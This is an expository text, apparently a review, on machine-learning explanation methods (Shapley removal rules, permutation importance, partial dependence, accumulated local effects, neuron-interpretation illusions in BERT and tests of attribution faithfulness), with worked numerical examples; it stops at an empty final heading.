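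Permutation importance and partial dependence also combine a feature value from one case with the other features of a different case. Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2019), in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*, point out that in a model with both sex and pregnancy as features, shuffling pregnancy status produces pregnant men as often as pregnant women. The training data contain no pregnant men, so the model's output for them depends on how it happens to extrapolate.

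To measure the consequences, Hooker and colleagues simulated an outcome that was a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. The first five features had a weight of 1, and the others had weights of 0, 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. They fitted random forests, neural networks and linear models to 2,000 cases and ranked the features by permutation importance. When all the features were independent, all three kinds of model gave the right order. When the first two features had a correlation of 0.9, the forests and networks ranked them above the three other features with a weight of 1, and often above the feature with a weight of 1.2. The linear models still gave the right order.

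A smaller simulation shows how this happens. The outcome was x₁ plus noise, and x₂ was irrelevant but correlated with x₁ at 0.9. The cases therefore lay along a diagonal band, with almost none that combined a high x₁ with a low x₂. A decision tree predicts by averaging the training cases in the same rectangular region. In an empty corner, the rectangle may extend to the data along either axis, so some trees average cases with a similar x₁ and others average cases with a similar x₂. The forest therefore responds to x₂ in the corners, though hardly at all within the band. Shuffling x₂ moves many cases into the corners, so the irrelevant feature appears important. Neural networks have a different problem. When Hooker and colleagues trained 100 on data of this kind, predictions varied much more between networks outside the band than within it.

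How serious this is depends on what the importance score is meant to describe. Hooker and colleagues want to understand the relationship that generated the data, and for that purpose the inflated scores are errors. They distinguish this from a model audit, which takes the fitted model as given and summarises its behaviour. In an audit, a positive score for x₂ is correct, because the forest does respond to x₂ in the corners. An auditor may still not care about behaviour that no real applicant will encounter.

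An auditor also cannot always avoid impossible cases, because any method that identifies which of two inseparable features a model uses has to rely on them. Suppose that X₁ and X₂ are always equal. Then the models f = x₁ and g = x₂ give the same output for every real case, and conditional removal gives them identical scores. Marginal removal gives them different scores, but only by running them on cases where x₁ and x₂ differ, which never occur.

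Hooker and colleagues recommend that people who want to learn about the data use measures that require at least one more model. One method replaces a feature's values with draws from a model of how it depends on the other features. Others drop or shuffle the feature and retrain the predictor. With squared error and a perfect predictor, all these methods measure the same quantity, the accuracy lost without the information that only that feature provides. In data on hourly bicycle rentals with 14 features, temperature ranked high when the researchers shuffled it and tested the original random forest, but quite low when they shuffled it and trained a new one. Presumably the new forest recovered much of the same information from other features. Two features that can replace each other will both look unimportant by these measures, which is the opposite of the bias from shuffling without retraining.

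### Choosing a rule by purpose

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that neither rule is right in general. They recommend marginal removal for explaining a particular model and conditional removal for learning about the process that produced the data, and they give one experiment for each purpose.

For the first, they trained a logistic regression on data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, to predict whether a borrower would default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by Shapley value and set up to ten of them to their averages, one at a time in that order, to see how fast the predicted log-odds of default fell. The log-odds fell much further when they followed the marginal ranking.

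This result was almost certain in advance because the log-odds in a logistic regression are a weighted sum of the features, so setting a feature to its average lowers them by exactly its marginal Shapley value. The experiment confirms that conditional scores are a poor guide to changing a model's output, since applicants who follow them may change features that the model doesn't use. It doesn't show that applicants could make these changes in real life, or that doing so would make them more likely to repay.

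The second experiment used the activity of 1,000 genes in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Chen and colleagues picked 40 genes at random and defined an artificial drug response as the sum of their activity plus noise, so they knew which genes were the true causes. They fitted a lasso, a linear regression that sets many coefficients to zero, and ranked the genes by the average size of their Shapley values. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 causal genes than the marginal one at each position in the list.

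This happens because the lasso tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest, sometimes including the causal one. Marginal removal then gives the causal gene a score of zero, whereas conditional removal gives it some of the credit of the gene that replaced it. But conditional removal also gives credit to every other gene in the group, causal or not. This is useful for choosing genes to test in a laboratory, where missing a cause may be worse than including a few non-causal genes. In the simulation, all the causes were among the measured genes, which researchers cannot assume in a real study. Both rules can also give credit to a suppressor variable, which is unrelated to the outcome but helps the model cancel noise.

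Chen and colleagues found that changing the model worked about as well as changing the rule for removing features. They used marginal removal with both a lasso and an elastic net, a linear regression that spreads its coefficients over correlated features. The elastic net recovered more of the causal genes. Fitting it took seconds, while calculating the conditional scores took six hours on a laptop.

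The label "true to the data" is slightly misleading, since a conditional score still describes a model's predictions. In another test, Chen and colleagues predicted five-year mortality for 25,535 Americans from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index received credit under conditional removal, even though the model did not use it, because it is correlated with features the model did use. That credit does not show whether body mass index affects mortality.

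### Objections to both rules

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) describes the choice of rule as a catch-22. It objects to marginal removal because it creates impossible cases. If a dataset has a column x₃ that is the product of x₁ and x₂, nearly every case created this way will break that relationship. Conditional removal avoids the problem, but it requires a model of how every subset of the features predicts the rest, which is hard to estimate when there are many features.

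Conditional scores also depend on which features one chooses to list. Suppose that the lender's dataset records income twice, per month and per year, and that the score still depends only on the postcode. The conditional score of the postcode becomes

φ = ⅓(1 − 0) + ⅔(1 − 0.8) ≈ 0.47

and each income column gets about 0.27. Income's total rises from 0.4 to 0.53, so it now exceeds the score of the only feature that the model uses. Neither the model nor the applicants have changed. Marginal removal still gives 1 to the postcode and 0 to both income columns.

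Some objections apply to any Shapley value, even when the features are independent and the two rules agree. For f = x₁x₂, with both features averaging 0, v(S) is 0 until both features are known, so each gets half of the prediction regardless of its own value. A case with x₁ = 10 and x₂ = 0.1 therefore has the same scores as one with x₁ = x₂ = 1. Kumar and colleagues also give a single-feature example, f = 2 − (x − 1)², where X has mean 0 and variance 1. The average prediction is 0, so a person with x = 1 gets a prediction and a Shapley value of 2. That person might reasonably take the positive score as a reason to raise x, but doing so would lower the prediction, which is already at its maximum.

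Chen and colleagues replied to the catch-22 that having two rules is not a flaw if each answers a question someone wants to ask. Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, takes a similar view but concedes that the choice is not settled. Gnasso simulated data in which x₁ and x₂ have a correlation of 0.8, and used the model f = 2x₁ + x₃, which ignores x₂. A dataset-level measure of importance divided the variance of the predictions among the features. The true importance of x₂ is 1.28 under conditional removal and 0 under marginal removal. With 500 cases per dataset, the conditional method detected x₂ in all 60 simulated datasets, and the marginal method detected it in 5% of them, the expected rate of false alarms. Each method recovered its own target, so estimation error does not explain the disagreement between them.

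Gnasso's method also provides confidence intervals for conditional importance, which earlier software did not offer with any established guarantee. This partly answers the objection that conditional scores are too hard to estimate. The intervals work well for weakly correlated features, but when two features had a correlation of 0.9, their 95% intervals contained the true value only 73% and 68% of the time. More data did not fix this. Gnasso recommends reporting a single importance for a group of nearly interchangeable features, which would also help with the duplicated income column, though someone still has to decide which features belong in a group. Neither reply addresses the examples with a product or a maximum, which do not depend on the rule.

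Kumar and colleagues also called for methods that suit their users, and less realistic rules may do this better. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) includes a variant of marginal removal that draws each unknown feature separately, which also breaks the correlations among those features. This variant creates even more impossible cases than ordinary marginal removal, but the analysts in the study rated it the clearest.

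### Why "interventional SHAP" is easy to misread

Marginal removal is widely known as "interventional" SHAP. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) writes it with the do(·) notation of causal inference. SHAP's software for tree models has an option called "interventional", which its documentation describes as handling dependent features "according to the rules dictated by causal inference". By default, the software uses this option if the user supplies a background dataset, and otherwise uses a rule based on how many training cases went down each branch of the trees. Two people can therefore get different scores for the same model without knowingly choosing a rule.

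The name is accurate in the sense Janzing and colleagues intend, since the method intervenes on the model's input fields. But do(income = 1) could also mean raising a person's income, after which they might move to a wealthier postcode. Heskes and colleagues explain that marginal scores include only a feature's direct effect on the prediction, not its effects through other features. They propose Shapley values based on a causal graph to include these indirect effects.

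The lender's model shows how much this can matter. Income and postcode could have a correlation of 0.8 because income affects where people live, because where people live affects their income, or because something else affects both. The table gives the expected change in the lender's score if an applicant's real income rose from 0 to 1, along with the two Shapley values of income for the applicant with x₁ = x₂ = 1.

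| | Income affects postcode | Postcode affects income | A common cause affects both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected effect of raising real income on the score | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Marginal ("interventional") Shapley value of income | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Conditional Shapley value of income | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Both Shapley values stay the same across the columns because they depend only on the model and the distribution of the features, which is identical in all three. The marginal value matches the real effect in two of the columns, but one cannot tell from the calculation whether the applicant is in one of them. The 0.8 is also only a change in the lender's score. A higher income could have a larger or smaller effect on whether the applicant repays the loan, and estimating that effect would require knowing what causes repayment, which f does not describe.

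## What is lost when explanations are summed over a dataset

The rules for removing a feature agree when the features are independent, but dataset-level tools can still describe the same model in conflicting ways. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are independent and each is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The model f = x₁x₂ is always right, so the outcome is y = f. Changing the sign of x₁ flips every prediction.

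### Two small models

The partial dependence curve of x₁ is nevertheless flat. If we set x₁ to a in every case, the prediction is a when x₂ = 1 and −a when x₂ = −1, so the average is 0 for every value of a.

SHAP splits a product like this one equally between its two features, so φ₁ = ½x₁x₂. This is +0.5 in half the cases and −0.5 in the other half. The mean score is therefore 0, while the mean absolute score, which importance rankings usually use, is 0.5.

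The model's squared error is 0 before shuffling. Shuffling x₁ reverses its sign in about half of the cases, and each of these then has a squared error of 2² = 4. The average error rises to about 2, and this increase is the permutation importance of x₁.

Now suppose the outcome is y = x₁ and the model is f = x₁ + 0.5n, where n is noise that is +1 or −1 at random and independent of x₁. Two people who differ only in n get predictions that differ by 1. But every prediction is off by exactly 0.5, so the squared error is 0.25 both before and after we shuffle n, and the permutation importance of n is 0.

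| Feature | Partial dependence, from −1 to +1 | Mean SHAP value | Mean absolute SHAP value | Permutation importance | Change in a prediction when the feature flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ in x₁x₂ | 0 to 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| x₁ in x₁ + 0.5n | −1 to 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| n in x₁ + 0.5n | −0.5 to 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

All of these numbers are correct, but they measure different things. Screening features by their curves would discard x₁ in the first model, and screening by permutation importance would discard n in the second. The mean SHAP value is useless for screening because, with independent features, it is always 0 if the cases being explained also supply the stand-in values.

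Permutation importance can be negative even for a feature the model depends on entirely. If y = x₁ and the model has learned f = −x₁, the error is 4 in every case, and shuffling x₁ reduces it to 2 on average.

The score also depends on whether one uses the training data or new cases. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features An Explanation and Alternatives*, prove that for a linear model fitted by least squares, the expected permutation importance of a feature on the training data is 2β²Var(x), where β is its coefficient. For n this would be 0.5 instead of 0. The formula doesn't apply to n because least squares leaves the model's errors uncorrelated with every feature in the training data, whereas here the error y − f is −0.5n. For any linear model, the expected importance is

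2β²Var(x) + 2βCov(x, y − f)

which for n is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. So if a least-squares model picks up a noise feature by accident from a small training set, the feature will have positive importance on that set and an importance of about 0 on new cases. The first result correctly shows that the model uses the feature, and the second that using it does not help.

### Accumulated local effects

Partial dependence also runs the model on impossible cases. Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, introduced accumulated local effects to avoid this. The method cuts the range of feature j into K intervals with edges z₀, z₁, …, z_K. For the cases in each interval, it moves the feature from the lower edge to the upper edge, leaves the other features alone, and averages the change in the prediction. The height of the curve at a value a is the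 sum of these averages up to a:

ALEⱼ(a) = Σₖ (1/nₖ) Σᵢ [f(zₖ, rᵢ) − f(zₖ₋₁, rᵢ)] − c

The first sum runs over the intervals up to the one containing a, and the second over the nₖ cases in interval k. rᵢ stands for the other features of case i, and the constant c makes the average height 0.

The lender's score depends only on the postcode, which has a correlation of 0.8 with income. If we averaged the scores of applicants with similar incomes and plotted them against income, the curve would rise by 0.8 for each unit of income, because richer applicants tend to live in richer postcodes. Accumulated local effects instead compare each applicant with a copy who has a slightly different income and the same postcode, so the method uses only applicants who could plausibly exist. The two scores are always equal, so the curve is flat.

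Apley tested the method on 200 simulated cases close to the line x₂ = x₁, with the outcome x₁ + x₂². For a decision tree fitted to these data, the partial dependence curve was much too high at low values of x₁, because it included the tree's poor predictions for cases with a low x₁ and a high x₂. The accumulated curves stayed close to the true line and parabola. In a noisier version with neural networks, they stayed close in all 50 simulated datasets, while many of the partial dependence curves were too inaccurate to be useful. The method is also faster, because it runs the model only twice per case, while a partial dependence curve with 50 points requires 50 runs.

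Accumulated local effects need more data than partial dependence. Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation*, show that with n cases, the sampling variance of a partial dependence curve shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The variance of an accumulated curve with K intervals is closer to K/n, because each step uses only the cases in one interval. In one simulation, they deliberately overfitted a model made of many small trees, then computed the curves from either 1,250 training cases or 250 held-out cases. With the held-out cases, the total variance was higher, at 0.11 instead of 0.09 for partial dependence and 4.7 instead of 1.0 for accumulated local effects. They found little bias from using the training data, so they recommend using it for both kinds of curve, or averaging over several splits of the data. This advice does not apply to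 permutation importance, as the noise feature shows.

Accumulated local effects do not solve the problem with f = x₁x₂. Moving x₁ from −1 to +1 changes the prediction by 2x₂, which again averages 0. If x₁ and x₂ are instead normally distributed with mean 0, standard deviation 1 and correlation ρ, the curve is no longer flat, but it is hard to interpret. The slope of the prediction in x₁ is x₂, which averages ρx₁ among cases with a given x₁, and adding up these average slopes gives ½ρ(x₁² − 1). (Apley's manuscript omits the ½.) For a positive ρ, the curve is U-shaped, while partial dependence stays at 0.

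The U shape correctly shows that a small increase in x₁ tends to raise the prediction when x₁ is positive and lower it when x₁ is negative. But moving a case from −1 to +1 would change the prediction by 2x₂, while the curve has the same height at both points, so a reader might conclude that nothing would change. Apley considers the choice between the two curves largely academic, because neither means much without the interaction. A second-order version of the method, which changes two features together, recovers the interaction. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) derives importance scores from both versions, so a feature can count as important even if its own curve is flat.

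### Individual curves and regions

The simplest way to avoid cancellation is not to average. An individual conditional expectation curve shows how the prediction for one case changes as one feature varies, and partial dependence is the average of these curves. For f = x₁x₂, half of the individual curves rise from −1 to 1 and the other half fall from 1 to −1. Plotted together, they form a cross that makes the feature's effect visible, whereas their average is a flat line at zero.

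Curves that are not parallel indicate an interaction. *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (2013) also plots the slopes of these curves to find where the interaction occurs. In a simulated example, a feature affected the predictions only by changing the effects of two others, and the slopes showed that this change occurred in a narrow band between −0.025 and 0.025.

But a plot of thousands of curves is hard to read, and any curve can include impossible combinations of feature values. When Hooker and Mentch gave two features a correlation of 0.9, the individual curves for neural networks differed greatly from the true relationship. The researchers drew each curve as a solid line only over values that were plausible given the case's other features, which at least shows readers where the model is extrapolating.

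Regional methods divide the data into groups whose individual curves have similar shapes, and average within each group. *REPID* (2022) does this for partial dependence. For f = x₁x₂, the groups would be the cases with x₂ = 1, where the curve of x₁ rises, and those with x₂ = −1, where it falls. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (2023) presents a method that finds regions suited to several features at once, and that can also use curves that extrapolate less than partial dependence does.

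The reader now has several curves per feature, and the result depends on a search for good regions. A search that splits on one feature at a time can miss some interactions. If f = x₁x₂x₃, splitting on x₂ leaves half of the curves for x₁ rising and half falling in both regions, so the split appears useless. A further split on x₃ is needed to separate the rising curves from the falling ones. Koriche and Bounia describe a similar difficulty in choosing a small set of features that determines most of a model's predictions. If f = x₁x₂, a greedy search, which adds the most useful feature at each step, gains nothing by starting with x₁ or x₂ alone, although the two together determine f completely. Koriche and Bounia's method looks for interactions directly, and on neural networks it found the best set more often than the greedy search.

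### The dataset as part of the explanation

All of these tools average over some collection of cases, so Cavus, Stańdo and Biecek (2023), in *Glocal Explanations of Expected Goal Models in Soccer*, write a global explanation as a function of both the model and the dataset. They use one model to predict whether a shot will become a goal, then explain it separately for the shots of a particular team or player, since an average over all shots would be of little help to a coach.

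The choice of dataset can reverse a feature's apparent effect. Suppose two hospitals use the model f = x₁x₂ as a risk score. At the first hospital, 90% of patients have x₂ = 1, so x₂ averages 0.8 and the partial dependence curve of x₁ rises from −0.8 to 0.8. At the second, only 10% have x₂ = 1, so the curve falls from 0.8 to −0.8. The hospitals would report opposite effects of x₁, even though the model would give a patient the same score at either one.

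Even without interactions, a feature's importance depends on how much it varies in the dataset. By the least-squares formula above, halving a feature's spread reduces its permutation importance to a quarter. Age may therefore have a low importance score at a clinic that treats only people in their eighties, even if the model uses age heavily.

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) shows how far this can mislead people who have only one dataset. BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, converts a sentence into 768 numbers, which researchers call neurons. To find out what a neuron represents, they often collect the sentences that give it the highest values and look for a common theme. The study applied this method to 164,246 questions from Quora. The top sentences for neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs, so the neuron seemed to represent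 song titles.

They then ran the same model on other texts. In Wikipedia, the top sentences for neuron 221 described historical events and began with a date. In online novels, the top sentences described someone taking an object out of a pocket or briefcase.

To see how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues used four collections with 624,712 sentences in total. Annotators read sets of ten sentences, knowing which collection they came from but not how the researchers had chosen them. Each set contained the top sentences for one of 25 randomly selected neurons, the top sentences for a random weighted combination of neurons, or sentences picked at random.

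| How the ten sentences were chosen | Number of sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest values of one neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Highest values of a random combination | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| At random | 29 | 14% | 38% |

The patterns were thus mostly real properties of the sentences. But neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections, and random combinations produced patterns as often as neurons did. A clear theme is therefore weak evidence that a neuron has a meaning of its own.

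Bolukbasi and colleagues offer three explanations. First, the collections occupy different regions of BERT's 768-dimensional space, so the most extreme sentences in one are unlike those in another. Second, sentences with similar content lie close together, so the ten most extreme are often near neighbours with a shared topic, whatever the neuron represents. Third, some annotators see patterns more readily than others; one reported an average of 0.56 patterns per set, and another reported 1.6.

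Some neurons in the study do track certain words in all four collections, though looking at ten extreme sentences is a poor way to find them. For 915 common words, Bolukbasi and colleagues divided each collection into five groups by a neuron's value and checked whether the word became steadily more or less frequent from one group to the next. It did for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs within a single collection. It did for 1.9% of pairs in all four, whereas chance alone would produce 1.7% in just one.

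Later researchers have disagreed about how widely the warning applies. *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) takes the study to show that no theme found within a single dataset reflects what a neuron encodes. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that its own results may escape the problem because it examines neurons that promote one particular next word, which probably behave more consistently, and draws its examples from a dataset compiled from many sources. It concedes that the illusion could return if a neuron reached its highest values in only one type of text. Using several datasets, as Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend, makes the mistake less likely, but it cannot show what a neuron does on kinds of text that are missing from all of them.

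### Describing what separates two sets of texts

Other tools leave out the predictive model and describe how texts with different labels differ. *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng et al., 2025) first converts each text into a list of numbers. A sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rebuild its input from a few active features, then turns each list into features that people can often interpret. A lasso regression selects the features that best predict the label. Finally, a language model reads texts in which a selected feature is strongly or weakly active and describes that feature, for example as "mentions being surprised or shocked". Each description is a hypothesis about what predicts the label.

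The first check is whether the description fits the feature. Another language model judges which of 200 texts match the description, and the researchers keep the candidate that agrees best with the feature. A description with a poor fit may not predict the label even if the feature does. Let S be the difference in the average outcome between texts with and without some property, with outcomes between 0 and 1. Movva and colleagues prove that

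|S(description) − S(feature)| ≤ (1 − m) / q

Here m is how often the feature is active when the description applies, or how often the description applies when the feature is active, whichever is smaller. Similarly, q is the smaller of the share of texts where the feature is inactive and the share where the description does not apply, both of which are usually close to 1. If S is 0.30 for the feature, q = 0.95 and m = 0.9, then S is at least 0.19 for the description. If m is 0.6 instead, the theorem gives no guarantee.

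*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a stricter test, in which a language model uses only the description to predict where the feature will be active in a new text. The score measures how well these predictions correlate with the feature's real activity.

The second check is whether the descriptions predict the label in held-out texts, which were not used to generate them. Movva and colleagues produced 20 descriptions for each of three datasets: pairs of news headlines, restaurant reviews and speeches in the US Congress. A language model marked which held-out texts matched each description, and a regression used all 20 descriptions to predict the label. A description counted as significant if its p-value was below 0.05/20 = 0.0025, a threshold that corrects for testing 20 descriptions. Of the 60 descriptions, 45 were significant, compared with at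 most 24 for any of three other methods.

Passing this test doesn't show why a pattern predicts the label. One competing method predicted restaurant ratings slightly better, but some of its best descriptions, such as "expresses disappointment with the overall dining experience", merely restate the rating. In the speeches, one of the strongest signs of a Republican speaker was the phrase "I ask unanimous consent", which reflects procedure rather than belief. Republicans controlled both chambers at the time, so they probably handled more of the routine business, and the pattern might not hold in another Congress.

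The headlines offer better evidence because the website Upworthy randomly assigned readers different headlines for the same article. The wording therefore caused any difference in clicks. But a headline that mentions surprise usually differs from the alternatives in other ways too, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of surprise.

*Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (Xu, Liu and Ai, 2026) adapts the method to compare texts within groups, such as speeches about policy or bills from one period. In one test, they built two sets of bill summaries, A and B. Before 2011, A covered five topics and B five others, and after 2011 the sets swapped topics. Over the whole period the differences cancel, just as in f = x₁x₂. The original method's descriptions scored 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1 for how well they matched the true topics,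 and letting each feature's effect depend on the period raised the score to 0.58. But the researcher has to know in advance that the period matters, and Xu and colleagues stress that their method cannot correct for groupings the researcher leaves out or turn the results into causal claims.

These tools can also compare language models' outputs. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that Grok-4's responses asked the user for more context 45.6 percentage points more often than GPT-5's. This result describes what the models wrote, but doesn't explain what in the prompt or the network led them to write it. *Position* (2025), a paper on the uses of sparse autoencoders, likewise treats finding concepts that predict a label as a separate problem from explaining how a language model completes a task.

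A model may not use every pattern that predicts the label. If two phrases almost always occur together and one predicts the label, the other does too, but a classifier may respond to only one of them. A model can also use a feature that does not predict the label by itself. In the first small model at the start of this section, the average outcome is the same whether x₁ is +1 or −1, and the same is true of n in the second. A search for features that separate the labels would miss both. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) does not filter features by how well they predict an outcome, so it keeps such features on the list, but this does not show whether a model uses them.

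Replacing the labels with the model's own predictions would reveal n, but it would also pick up any feature correlated with one the model uses. If the classifier is built from the described features, as in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, its weights show which features it uses. For any other model, one has to change the pattern in the text, keep the rest as similar as possible, and see whether the prediction changes.

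## Testing whether attributions find the features a model uses

Changing an input and watching the output is also the natural way to test an attribution, but a tester needs to know the correct scores. Although we can compare a prediction with what later happened, ordinary datasets don't include correct attributions. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, cite a review that counted more than 400 measures of explanation quality, as well as several studies that found common measures unreliable. They prefer artificial data built so that the correct attributions are known in advance.

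A researcher might know in advance which features generate the outcome or which features the model uses. These can differ because a model can ignore a true cause and rely on something correlated with it. A faithful explanation of that model will then not match the process that generated the data.

### Tests with a known answer

In *Explainability in machine learning*, a June 2026 post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Cickovic and Serafino simulated datasets with 50,000 rows and 50 features, where the outcome was a weighted sum of features plus noise. They fitted a linear regression, a random forest, a gradient-boosted model (a sum of many small trees) and a neural network to each dataset. They then ranked the features with SHAP, LIME, partial dependence and permutation importance, and compared each ranking with the order of the weights used to generate the outcome. They ran this procedure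 500 times.

With independent features, the rank correlation was close to 1, meaning the orders were nearly identical. With correlated features, the median rank correlation typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and in some runs the rank correlation was negative. The correlations between features were not extreme, with a median size of about 0.20.

Cickovic and Serafino conclude that these methods can obscure what drives a model's behaviour. Their test cannot quite establish this, because the true weights describe the data, not the fitted models. In Hooker and colleagues' simulations, random forests responded to an irrelevant feature that was correlated with a relevant one, so a faithful explanation had to assign it importance. A low rank correlation may therefore come from the model, the explanation or both. The result is still a good reason not to use such rankings to learn what generates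 an outcome. Cickovic and Serafino suggest scoring groups of related features together and examining how outputs respond to planned changes in the inputs.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues instead define the truth by intervening on the model. They start from computer-generated birds made of six parts, such as a beak, wings and feet, whose species depends on the combination of parts. The true importance of a part is

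g = f(image) − f(image without the part)

The training images include birds with missing parts, so removing a part does not create a kind of image the model has never seen. The researchers reduced the birds to silhouettes, and also turned each outline into a series of up to 1,251 numbers. For tabular data, they trained a network on three features with values between 0 and 1 in steps of 0.01, and defined a feature's importance as the change in the output when that feature drops by one step.

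They compared nine explanation methods with these ground truths on a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match. No method exceeded 0.38 on the silhouettes or 0.52 on the series. On the tabular data, the gradient (the slope of the output with respect to each feature) scored 0.98, SHAP 0.60 and LIME 0.56.

The gradient's success was almost guaranteed, since the change in the output over one small step is very nearly the slope times 0.01. SHAP instead measured each feature's contribution compared with a baseline of 0. For the model f = 3x₁ + x₂ and the case (0.1, 0.9), the slopes are 3 and 1, so x₁ has 75% of the importance by the gradient. The contributions are 0.3 and 0.9, so x₁ has only 25% by SHAP. Both calculations are correct, but the similarity between them is only 0.5.

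Removing one part at a time also tests mainly for necessity, which is only one meaning of "reason". If a network can recognise a species from either its beak or its feet, like the fire alarm with two detectors, removing either one changes nothing and both get a true importance of 0. A method can therefore fail the test because it measures a different kind of reason. The low scores on silhouettes are harder to explain this way because every method did badly there, although the researchers' segmentation of the images and choice of baseline may have contributed.

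### Explanations that work backwards from the output

In *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?*, Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025) suspect that some explanations credit a feature because it correlates with the prediction, even if it didn't help produce it. To test this, they trained models normally, then added a misleading feature only to the test data. When the task was to tell circles from squares, for example, they added a bright pixel to the corner of every test image of a square. The network could not have learned this signal during training, so they expect a good explanation to ignore it.

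Their inversion score runs from 0 (best) to 1 (worst):

IS = √[(R² + (1 − F)²) / 2]

R is the correlation between changes in a feature's attribution and changes in the output when the feature is perturbed. F is the average effect of masking a feature, weighted by the attributions. When the researchers planted the pixel, SHAP's score rose from 0.46 to 0.63. In a tabular task with a neural network, its score rose from 0.26 to 0.42. The match between SHAP's attributions and the features that generated the outcome fell only from 0.88 to 0.83 in that task.

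This score can rate a correct explanation poorly. Suppose a model computes ½x₁ + ½x₂, both inputs are 1, and the baseline is 0. The correct attributions are both 0.5. Perturbing x₁ changes its attribution and the output by the same amount, so R = 1. Masking either feature changes the output by 0.5, so F = 0.5. The correct explanation therefore gets an inversion score of 0.79, worse than any result that Tan and colleagues report for real methods.

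It is also unclear whether the models used the planted features. A network trained without bright corner pixels may still respond to one, in which case an explanation that highlights the pixel is right. Deleting the pixel and comparing the outputs would test this. Even if the pixel has no effect on the output, conditional removal can give it credit by design, as it did for the lender's unused income.

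Tan and colleagues also propose a correction that shrinks attributions that fluctuate while the prediction stays the same. It reduced the damage from planted features by 1.8 percentage points on average, but increased it in 4 of the 15 combinations of model and method.

### Why a score may be no better than a guess

Experiments like these leave open whether a better test would have shown that the methods work. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022), published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024, takes a mathematical approach and assumes that the scores contain no estimation error. It treats an explanation as evidence in a hypothesis test, in which a user must use the scores to answer a yes-or-no question about the model, such as whether raising a feature would raise the output.

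A small example shows the difficulty. Suppose a lender's model uses only the number of credit cards an applicant has, and that 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 cards are equally common. Here are four possible models and their SHAP scores for an applicant with two cards:

| Model | 0 cards | 1 card | 2 cards | 3 cards | 4 cards | Average | SHAP score at 2 cards | Effect of a third card |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
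| A | 0 | 6 | 10 | 14 | 0 | 6 | +4 | +4 |
| B | 0 | 14 | 10 | 6 | 0 | 6 | +4 | −4 |
| C | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 6 | +4 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 2 | 6 | 10 | 12 | 6 | 0 | +4 |

With a single feature, the SHAP score is the prediction minus the average. The score is +4 for A, B and C, although a third card would help the applicant under A, hurt under B and make no difference under C. Under D the score is 0, but a third card would help as much as it would under A. Integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 cards also does not distinguish A, B and C, since it gives each a score of 10.

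Now consider any rule for answering "would a third card raise the output?" from the score. Suppose that on seeing +4, the rule answers "yes" with probability p. It is then right about A with probability p and right about B with probability 1 − p. Someone who never looked at the score and said "yes" with probability p would do equally well. Bilodeau and colleagues prove the general version:

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

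Sensitivity here is the lowest chance of a "yes" among all models for which "yes" is correct, and specificity is the lowest chance of a "no" among all models for which "no" is correct. With blind guessing, sensitivity and specificity add up to exactly 1.

The theorem applies to methods that are complete and linear. A complete method's scores add up to the difference between the prediction and a baseline. If two models are added together, a linear method's scores for the combined model are the sum of its scores for each one. The credit card example needs only completeness, and linearity extends it to more features. If we add the same function of income and age to A and B, each feature's score changes by the same amount in both models, so the two sets of scores remain equal.

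Integrated gradients and SHAP with marginal removal have both properties, but the theorem doesn't settle the case of SHAP with conditional removal. The theorem also requires a moderately rich class of models, including ones that behave differently near a case and compensate elsewhere, as A and B do. Neural networks easily meet this condition. The theorem covers questions such as how a model behaves near a case, whether it responds to a feature that ought to be irrelevant, and what an applicant could change to get a better decision.

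Bilodeau and colleagues also tested their proofs' conclusions with experiments on eight datasets, where SHAP and integrated gradients often did little better than guessing on tasks of this kind. They propose instead defining the task precisely and then querying the model directly. In the credit card example, running the model once with the number of cards set to three gives the answer.

A broader question needs more runs. One might ask how often the lender's score would rise if an applicant's income were up to 10% higher, draw random incomes from that range, and count. By a standard bound (Hoeffding's inequality), estimating such a share to within ε with probability 1 − δ takes

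n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

runs. For an error of one percentage point and 95% confidence, n is about 18,400, which is close to the roughly 20,000 evaluations that Bilodeau and colleagues mention. The number does not grow with the complexity of the model. But the answer covers only the question asked, and small regions where the model behaves differently may escape the sample. Someone also has to decide which changes are worth asking about, and an attribution might still help with that.

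### Is this only a worst case?

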